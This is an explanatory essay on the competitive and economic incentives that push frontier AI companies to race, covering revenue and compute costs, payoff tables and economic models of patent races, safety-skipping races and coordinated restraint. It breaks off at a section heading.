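# Competitive and economic incentives that keep firms pushing AI capabilities forward

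## How AI companies earn money and why rivalry matters

Frontier companies are businesses that build artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They have commercial reasons to make each model more capable than the last. A better model brings in more money, a company that falls behind may lose customers to rivals, and one that pulls ahead may end up with most of the market. These incentives matter for AI safety because a company that feels unable to slow down may build systems before anyone knows how to control them.

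*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic theory paper, begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would call for a pause, provided that all his rivals were sure to join it, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". To judge such remarks, readers need to know what AI companies sell, what they pay for, and what they stand to lose.

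### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Subscribers pay frontier companies a regular fee for access to an assistant, while businesses and software developers mostly pay according to how much they use the model. Investors supply the rest of the money in exchange for shares or notes that convert into shares.

Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed that October for its stock market listing (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Such revenue can grow very quickly, but it can also fall quickly. One speaker in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, recorded before the filing, doubted that outsiders could tell whether it would last.

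AI companies spend most of their money on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. They use part of this compute for inference, or running a finished model to answer customers, and the rest for research and training new models. Their next two largest expenses are staff, and sales and marketing. At Anthropic, each of these cost about a third as much as compute.

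Training a model is a fixed cost because the company spends the same amount whether a thousand people use the result or a hundred million. Inference is mostly a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit of service. A company that charged only enough to cover inference would never recover the cost of training, so it has to charge more than marginal cost and sell in large volume. Shapiro (2012) makes this point about research spending in every industry in *Competition and Innovation*. A price above marginal cost therefore does not prove that a company is overcharging. Economists use the word "rent" only for profit beyond what a company needs to stay in the business, which includes a normal return to investors for the risk they took.

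AI companies also take on compute commitments that are hard to cancel. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, of which about 70% by value require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. If they switch to a rival, Anthropic loses the income but still owes the data centre payments. Companies with such commitments therefore have another reason to protect their sales, and the surest way to do that is to offer a better model.

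Investors also push AI companies to improve their models. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors to expect rising costs and continuing losses while it invests in growth. People who buy shares on those terms are paying for profits from models that do not exist yet.

### Three motives that look alike

Rivalry accounts for only some of this. To see how much, suppose all of a frontier company's competitors closed tomorrow and no new ones could open.

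Even without a competitor, the company would still want better models, because a model that can do a week of an engineer's work sells for more than one that can do an hour of it. This plain profit motive may be weaker without rivals, for a reason discussed below.

A second motive, which exists only when a company has rivals, is fear of losing customers to them. The company may train a new model even if it adds little to current profit, because a rival's next release would otherwise cut that profit.

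The third motive is the hope of a dominant position. If economies of scale or network effects (a product gaining value as more people use it) let a small lead grow into most of the market, being first is worth far more than the next year's sales. If its rivals disappeared, the company would already have that position and nothing left to win. If newcomers could still enter, it would have to defend that position, and its motive would again be fear.

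Shapiro combines the second and third motives in his contestability principle, which is that firms innovate when they can gain or protect profitable sales by giving customers more. That is good enough for competition policy, but separating the motives helps when asking whether AI companies could slow down. An agreement that binds every rival removes the fear of losing customers, but the profit motive remains because each company still gives up the income from the models it did not build. The temptation to cheat on the agreement is also much larger if a company could win a lasting monopoly than if it could gain only one good quarter of earnings.

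Company documents rarely separate the three. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI closely, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. In this process, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. On his reading, Anthropic also holds that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan clearly reflects fear of rivals, but also the profit such a system would earn regardless of competition.

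AI companies can also have aims other than making money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Directors who take that duty seriously may accept a lower profit, and they decide how much lower.

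### Why a company with a good product may not want a better one

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why the profit motive to innovate might weaken without rivals. Suppose an established company earns 10 a year from its current product, and a new product that would replace it would earn 15. The established company gains only 5 by introducing the new product, because it already earns the other 10. A newcomer with nothing on sale gains the full 15. If the new product costs 8 to develop, the newcomer will build it, but the established company won't if it has no rivals.

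Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved a version of this for inventions that lower the cost of making an existing good. Later economists named it the replacement effect, since the monopolist's new profit replaces its old one. Arrow's monopolist is an extreme case because he assumed barriers to entry so high that nobody else could invent anything. He counted a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with inventions of their own, as closer to competition. By that test, a leading AI company with several others at work on the next model is not a monopolist, though the replacement effect would apply to it if those rivals went away.

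Even then the effect might be smaller than the example suggests. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, Gilbert (2006) notes that a monopolist with a new product can keep selling the old one and charge different customers different prices, while a newcomer has only the new product. An AI company that offers a cheap older model beside an expensive new one is doing what the monopolist does, and it may gain more than the 5 in the example.

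Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had raised a different objection to Arrow in 1982. In their model, the newcomer can compete for the invention. In the same example, if the newcomer gets the new product, the established company's profit might fall from 10 to 4 while the newcomer earns 7. The established company would earn 15 with the product and 4 without it, so the product is worth 11 to it. It is worth only 7 to the newcomer, which would otherwise earn nothing. If the higher spender wins, the established company can outbid the newcomer and keep it out.

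That 11 is the sum of 5, which the company would have gained even without a rival (plain profit, in the terms used above), and 6, the income it would otherwise lose to one (fear). In this example the rival more than doubles the incentive to innovate. The established company outbids the newcomer because two competing sellers earn less together (4 plus 7) than a single seller would (15), since competition pushes prices down. If the new product is so good that it makes the old one worthless, the established company would earn nothing without it and the newcomer would earn the full 15, so both will bid the same.

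Critics challenged the assumption that the higher spender is certain to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modeled spending as only improving the odds and found that the established firm then invests less than the challenger. The established firm keeps earning its old profit until someone makes the discovery, so it has less reason to hurry. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that Gilbert and Newbery's result also fails if the winner can sell the patent, since a newcomer who is better at research then always wins the race. Gilbert accepts that the result needs these conditions, but adds that it can still hold under uncertainty when the old product is a close substitute for the new one. In some numerical examples, the established firm then invests more than twice as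 much as the potential entrant.

None of these models fits AI exactly, because they mostly assume a patent that shuts everyone else out, and nobody can patent a level of capability. A frontier company that gets there first gains a head start of uncertain length. The models' reasoning about rivalry still applies, though. A rival raises the value of a new model to a company that is already doing well, because the company can no longer count on keeping what it has if it doesn't improve. The theory doesn't settle which company will spend the most. In some of the models Gilbert surveys, firms compete hardest when they are level and a firm far behind gives up; in others, the firm behind spends more to catch up.

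### Two games with different remedies

Arrow worried that there would be too little invention, because an inventor seldom collects the full benefit of an idea. The benefit that goes to other people is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that the decision-maker ignores because it falls on others. A dangerous technology adds a negative externality. If an AI system causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in building it.

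Some of the harm would fall on the companies too, and this changes what they want from each other. Suppose companies A and B can each either race, developing capabilities as fast as their resources allow, or hold back. In this invented example, each earns 10 if both hold back. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns 4. If both race, each earns 12, because better models enlarge the market they share. Racing also carries a chance of a disaster that destroys both companies' profits. That chance depends on how advanced the leading model is, so it is the same whether one company races or both do.

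If the chance of disaster is one in four, the payoffs shrink by a quarter in every outcome where at least one firm races. A's expected profit comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 3 | 9, 9 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 9 by racing and 3 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 9 each when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

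Now raise the chance of disaster to one in two and change nothing else.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B races, A still prefers to race (6 against 2). But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well (10 against 8), because racing alone would risk a safe profit. This is a coordination game, which can settle with both companies racing or both holding back. Once both hold back, neither has a reason to change.

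In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise not to race achieves nothing even when both sides believe it, because if B keeps its promise, A does best by breaking its own. Someone has to penalize racing. A penalty of more than 2 would make A keep its promise as long as B did, and a penalty of more than 6 would make A hold back even if B raced. A regulator or a contract could impose the penalty. The companies might also enforce restraint themselves if they interact repeatedly and each can threaten to resume racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out this possibility in detail.

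The coordination game needs no penalty, because A's only reason to race is that it lacks confidence in B. With the numbers in the second table, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and race otherwise. Anything that lets A see what B is doing, such as inspections or published training plans, can therefore be enough. But the two companies may disagree about the danger. If B believes the chance of disaster is one in four, the first table describes B's payoffs. B will then race whatever A does, and openness will not reassure A.

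When the risk of disaster is low, companies A and B both do better if they both race than if they both hold back. With a one in ten chance of disaster, each earns 10.8 if both race and 10 if both hold back, so they will race. The public may be worse off as a result. If a disaster would cause the public a loss of 200, the expected loss is 20, compared with a combined gain of 1.6 for the companies and whatever their customers gain from better models. An agreement between A and B would not help, because neither wants one. Only a rule or liability imposed from outside would make them take the public's loss into account.

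Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a full model in *Racing to Ruin*. When risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In their later paper, firms can speed up and slow down at will, and very high risk rules out racing altogether. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in front, and the rival then has its own reason to stop. A table in which each company chooses once cannot show this response. The later paper also assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they gave any weight to the wider harm.

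The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei fit both tables. Companies do better under mutual restraint than mutual racing in both the first table (10 against 9) and the second (10 against 6), so a chief executive in either position can sincerely say that everyone should slow down. A company's behavior once it is certain that its rivals have stopped would show which table applies. Hassabis's answer comes closer to that test than most public statements do, but he was describing what he would advocate, and no lead was within reach at the time.

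### Three views of the pressure

Some people think competition leaves companies no real choice. In their view, the companies are in a situation similar to the one in the first table, and a company that held back alone would lose its customers and investors to those that did not. Others reason that a disaster would ruin the companies too, so firms interested only in profit could hold back together if they could trust and observe one another. A third group thinks rivalry mostly does good, by lowering prices and improving products, and that its dangers are overstated. Some in this group suspect that a slowdown arranged with government help would mainly protect the excess profits of the leading companies.

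The three differ on a few questions of fact: how likely a disaster is, how much of the loss the companies themselves would bear, how many customers a small lead in capability wins and for how long, and whether one company can find out what another is building before it goes on sale.

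## The case that competition forces companies to race

The two payoff tables gave each company a choice between racing and holding back. In practice companies choose how fast to go, which makes the argument that competition forces them to race stronger. A company that goes a little faster gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger, because a disaster would also ruin its rivals and harm the public. Since every company faces this trade-off, they all go faster than any one of them would choose if it could set a single speed for the whole industry, even if none of them is greedy or careless.

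Economists had worked out the part about arriving early by 1980, in models of firms competing for a patent.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, described several identical firms trying to make the same discovery. Each firm pays a sum x at the start. The money buys a rate of discovery, h. A firm with a rate of 0.1 a year has roughly a 10% chance of making the discovery in the next year, if nobody has made it yet. The first to succeed takes a prize worth V and the others get nothing. Write a for the rivals' rates added together and r for the interest rate. The firm's expected payoff is then

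V × h / (a + h + r) − x

A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total discovery rate, h / (a + h), where h is the firm's own rate and a is its rivals' combined rate. The discount rate, r, lowers the value of the prize because the firm has to wait for it.

In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each has a success rate of 0.1 a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Before costs, each firm expects 40. If one doubles its rate to 0.2, its expected prize rises to 57 and its rival's falls to 29. The faster firm gains 17, but 11 of that comes from its rival. The other 6 is new value, created because the prize arrives sooner. The firm would pay up to 17 for a speed-up worth only 6 to the two firms together.

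For this reason, each firm in Loury's model spends more than it would if the firms set their spending jointly. Too many firms may also enter, since a newcomer considers its own chance of winning but not how much it lowers the other firms' chances.

How an added rival affects each firm's spending depends on when firms pay for research. Loury found that each firm spends less, because its chance of winning has shrunk, but that the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), Lee and Wilde instead assumed that firms pay most of the cost as they go, until one succeeds, and found that each firm spends more when a rival joins. A firm's gain from winning is the prize minus the value of still being in the race, and a new rival lowers that value, so each firm has more to gain by winning.

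AI companies have both kinds of cost. Data centre contracts they cannot cancel resemble Loury's stake, while salaries are closer to Lee and Wilde's running costs. So the theory doesn't settle whether a new competitor makes an existing company spend more. In both versions, though, the first discovery comes sooner with more firms, and each firm spends more than the joint optimum.

Even the effect on timing depends on how discovery works. In both models, past research does not improve a firm's odds, so a new firm has the same chance of success as an experienced one with the same budget. Gilbert describes other models in which knowledge accumulates and progress is predictable, and new competitors who start far enough behind do not affect the leader's pace. The assumption that knowledge accumulates fits frontier companies better, since they build each AI model on what they learned from earlier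 ones.

### Skipping precautions to win

Racing for a patent wastes money on duplicated research but endangers nobody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a dangerous race, in which teams can get ahead by skipping safety precautions.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds, and failure causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

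In an example with three teams, enmity is 1, maximum capability is 2, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All three start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point (0.01 divided by 2), which is worth 0.005 to it. The cut also gives its project a 1% chance of ending in disaster, but this is a loss only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in three. The expected loss is therefore 0.0033, less than the gain, so the team makes the cut. Its rivals have the same incentive and do the same. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's project is more likely to fail, and teams stop gaining from further cuts once safety has dropped to two-thirds. The chance of disaster is then one in three, and each team's chance of winning is still one in three, as it was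 at complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for other cases. With a maximum capability of 2, they produce these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Three teams, enmity 1** | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
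| **Three teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 25% | 32% |

In this model, more enmity between teams increases the danger. Adding teams also increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

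Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can become less safe when they know each other's capabilities. A leading team with this information knows how much caution it can take and still win. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to complete safety, so a leader with a rival close behind gives up nearly all its precautions. In the coordination game described earlier, by contrast, letting companies see each other's work helps them to hold back. The results differ because the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot slow down on condition that a rival does too.

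The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck partly decide which of two competitors wins. When a small lead no longer guarantees a win, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less. Emery and colleagues also let the loser's technology cause harm. The more the loser's precautions matter to overall safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side relies on the other to be careful.

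In some of these models, more rivals do not mean more danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each competitor decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if anyone crosses an unknown limit. The risk depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions. Anyone more careful than that competitor falls behind without making a catastrophe less likely, so everyone ends up equally reckless, at a level that depends on whichever competitor most wants to win. If the prize is small compared with the loss in a catastrophe, the risk is highest with two competitors, because with more of them a slight loosening is less likely to change who wins.

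Polborn's other main result supports the view that companies have no choice. If a small technological advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, all the competitors drop their restrictions entirely, even when winning is worth only a tiny fraction as much to them as avoiding a catastrophe.

### A prize with a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a different conclusion from Polborn's earlier model about the effect of the number of firms. It studies firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the earlier model, a restriction only reduced a firm's chance of winning. In the new one, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed,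 so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that number, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it, after accounting for the risk.

An invented example shows why this is rational. Suppose AGI is equally likely to earn the company that builds it 100 or to cause a disaster that costs every company 150, whoever builds it. Building AGI then has an expected value of −25. A company that stands aside while a rival builds it has the same chance of losing 150 but no chance of earning 100, so its expected value is −75. It races because −25 is better than −75, even though every company would be better off, at 0, if nobody built AGI. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the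 three economists work, Dziuda explains that firms would be harmed by a catastrophe "whether they're in the market or not" and might as well try to win.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, more resources can make AGI safer when it comes, because the firms put some of them into safety, while above that size they add to the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few companies.

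The article also offers an explanation for executives who warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a company can benefit from asking for regulation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when to invest under uncertainty and reaches a bleaker conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A greater risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. Fudenberg and Koh found that very high risk ends the racing, so the two models disagree about whether enough risk can stop a race. Much depends on the assumption in *Strategic Preemption* that the company that comes second gets little or nothing. If coming second is almost as bad as a catastrophe, a higher chance of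 catastrophe gives a company little reason to let its rival go first.

### How much slower a common rule would be

None of this shows how large the effect is. Gan (2026) tries to estimate it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

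The danger is expressed as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to an 11% probability of catastrophe. The hazard rises as models become more capable and as companies train stronger ones faster, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three companies.

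Going slower lets researchers learn more about safety before each new level of capability, and in Gan's figures a year of such work cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two-thirds. But companies also spend more months running models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, so a value of 1% means that the extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.01. In the model this value rises with the speed of development, so each company slows down until another month is worth less than the minimum it requires. Companies behave differently depending on that minimum.

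If a common rule set one research share for all three companies to maximize their joint profit, a month of delay would cost them only the interest on waiting, 0.25%. They would accept every month of delay that reduced the hazard by more than that.

A company deciding alone has less reason to slow down. Its own research creates a third of the hazard, so slowing down reduces total hazard by only a third as much as if all three companies slowed. But it still pays the full interest on its own delay, so it needs a saving three times as large, 0.75% a month. Gan calls this the hazard externality, since the rest of the harm from a company's speed falls on its rivals.

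One company will win a prize for commercial leadership on top of what it is worth anyway, and arriving early improves its odds. Gan sets the advantage so that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level. At the margin, each month of speed is therefore worth another 2.5% on top of the 0.25% in interest, for a total of 2.75%. A company's own restraint removes only a third of the hazard that common restraint would, so the company refuses to slow down unless a month of delay saves three times that total, or 8.3%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

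Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality one at a time. The results, when racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, are:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest only (no hazard externality)** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only (no contest)** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
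| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% nearly halts progress at first. Progress continues because, in the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Few governments or boards would accept such a rule, and Gan also works out a milder one that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year. Under the milder rule, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

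The share of the difference in risk that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard reacts three times as strongly to every reward for speed, and the prize is the largest of those rewards.

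More competitors make the race faster in this model. Two companies would put 11% of their compute into capability research and finish in about 28 months, while four or five would put in the maximum of 95% and finish in under 15. Gan gives each company its own compute, so his result doesn't depend on dividing a fixed pool among them, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do. It does partly depend on his assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each new company instead adds a hazard of its own, the individual companies may slow down, though the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

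Requiring companies to do more safety work reduces the risk less than one might hope. If all three companies had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking compute away from their customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

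Gan finds that companies would keep to the slow pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so they would have no contest to win. Because each company's research would also advance the whole industry, a company that sped up would bring the full hazard on itself along with the benefit of finishing earlier. The companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

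In practice, publication would fall well short of this. If a company releases its findings six months late, it keeps a six-month lead, and part of the contest returns. Companies would also have reason to keep their best research private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use whatever they published. The result is more useful for explaining why companies race than as a policy, because it shows that private leads cause most of the racing.

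A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. When one of the three adopts the share that the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound all three. The cautious company also loses most of its chance at the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a more hopeful model, in which a company that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan's calculations suggest that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company has at stake regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's own figures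 put the prize at exactly three times that stake, so rivals would not respond to a small slowdown. With four companies, the prize would have to be more than eight times the stake for rivals to slow down, and with two companies any prize is enough.

### What the numbers rest on

Gan assumed that racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward a head start to make them do so. At the level of risk he assumed, interest and the hazard externality are not enough to produce that share, so the calculated reward is large. Because he inferred this competitive pressure from an assumption rather than measuring it, his result is not evidence that companies feel that much pressure.

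The result is sensitive to how much a head start counts, which has not been measured. If it counted for half as much, the companies would put 8% of their compute into capability research, take 29 months and run a 49% risk. If it counted for twice as much, they would raise that share of compute to the 95% limit. People who believe that customers switch easily and come back just as easily have reason to expect a head start to count for less.

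Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative judgments. He also reports a case in which the risk is 25% and a common rule would cut it to about 4%. In that case, the contest explains 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

At lower levels of risk, the explanation changes again. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though he argues that the figure should be higher for a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is 10%, a month of delay at full speed avoids 0.63% of hazard. A company acting alone would need 0.75% to justify the delay, so it would race at that speed even with no prize to win. All three companies together would need only 0.25%, so they would still prefer to slow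 down. Someone who thinks the danger is modest can therefore accept that companies go too fast, but has much less reason to blame the hope of dominating the market and would gain less from a remedy.

The model also assumes that safety research is productive. If researchers learned nothing from an extra month, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, so racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. Gan set the rate of learning to match another judgment from the AI Futures Project, that a system of outside safety assessments and government risk limits would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%.

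The model also includes almost nothing about customers. A company in it can move compute from paying users to researchers without losing any income, which makes racing look cheaper than it is for a business that depends on usage fees. But the model also omits the extra revenue that better AI systems earn during the takeoff. Gan lists the omission among the limits of his work, and it could shift the result in either direction.

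Being first may also be worth less than it is in these models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make companies deploy AI too early when moving first is an advantage. But it can also make them wait too long, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run the risk itself. Which happens depends on whether a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes before it loses customers to the leader.

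The companies in Gan's model, like those in the two payoff tables, also choose only once, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down or cheats. Loury's firms cannot respond either, because they spend all their money at the start. Real companies release new models every few months and can change course each time.

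## The case that profit-seeking companies could hold back

A company that can watch its rival can stop and see whether the rival stops too, which the companies in Gan's model cannot do. A disaster that ended the industry would cost a leading company all its future profit, so even owners who care only about money would want the company to stop at some level of risk. Economists have tried to work out how high that level is, and what a company would need to know about its rival before it would be willing to stop.

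### How far two rivals would go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop technology at the same fixed speed until each permanently stops. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built.

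If a firm's rival has already stopped development, one more month of development raises the firm's profit in every later month by some percentage, but carries some percentage risk of losing all that profit. Both percentages apply to the same sum, so the firm can compare them directly. It continues as long as the percentage gain exceeds the risk. If development raises profit at a rate of 30% a year, the firm stops once the risk reaches 30% a year, which most people would consider far too late.

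When both firms are still developing, there is an upper and a lower limit on how far the leader will go. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop developing. Such a firm expects to pull ahead of a rival that is in fact keeping up, so it stops later than a well-informed firm would. If both real firms reach this point and one stops, the other sees that its rival really has stopped and does best to stop too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither gains by going on.

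The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival never advanced beyond its starting level. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist and assume that having a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm to stop therefore goes at least as far as the monopolist would.

In one example, better technology lowers a firm's production costs, and rivalry makes little difference. The monopolist stops when it has cut its unit cost to 60% of the starting level, where the chance of disaster is 22.5%. At the upper limit, unit cost falls to 56% of the starting level and the chance of disaster is 25.5%.

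Rivalry matters far more in another of their examples, where market shares depend on technology. Take their units of time as years. Progress enlarges what a firm can earn from a given market share by 30% a year, and a firm pulling ahead of a level rival gains share at a further 50% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. These values give:

| | Development stops after | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster |
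|---|---|---|---|
| **Both firms under a joint rule** | 1.0 years | 30% a year | 22% |
| **One firm, rival still at the start** | 1.9 years | 43% a year | 44% |
| **Two rivals, upper limit** | 3.5 years | 80% a year | 78% |

When market shares are this sensitive to technology, the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute lies at the upper limit. Each firm counts the customers it would take from its rival as a gain, although neither gains any while they stay level. Self-interest does stop them, but at a hazard well above the level that would be best for the two firms together. If technology had no effect on market shares, all three rows would be the same. The case for restraint is therefore weakest where a small lead wins many customers.

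### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The upper limit holds only if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. If there is a delay, a firm that stops first falls behind a rival that doesn't yet know, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, a firm is never better off stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium that ends in certain disaster, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

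The delay would have to be very long, at least in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. With a hazard of 100% a year, firms can keep racing forever in equilibrium only if news about each other takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that limit at about five years when the hazard is barely above 50%, the level at which stopping starts to make sense. A safe income is worth so much more than probable ruin that even a modest chance of the rival responding in time is enough to justify stopping. Companies that release models every few months learn about each other faster than that. With quicker news, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they go somewhat past the upper limit first.

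Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a company that sincerely thought AI was safe would behave the same way. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop together immediately or race forever. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, and two firms that are both willing to stop will probably do so. If the odds that the rival is willing are twice the threshold for high trust, the chance that two such firms race forever is at most one in four.

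Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make restraint less likely when trust is intermediate. Suppose the hazard is again 100% a year and each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather go on until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below seven months, each firm does better by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore remove the chance of restraint, while one that cut it to three months would restore it.

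All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider AI systems that stay dangerous after everyone has stopped building new ones. A firm then faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so it compares its gain only with the increase in hazard from further development. Even a severe risk gives it no reason to stop if further development wouldn't increase that risk. Higher background risk actually prolongs the race, because it leaves the firm less future profit to protect.

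### Keeping pace with safety research

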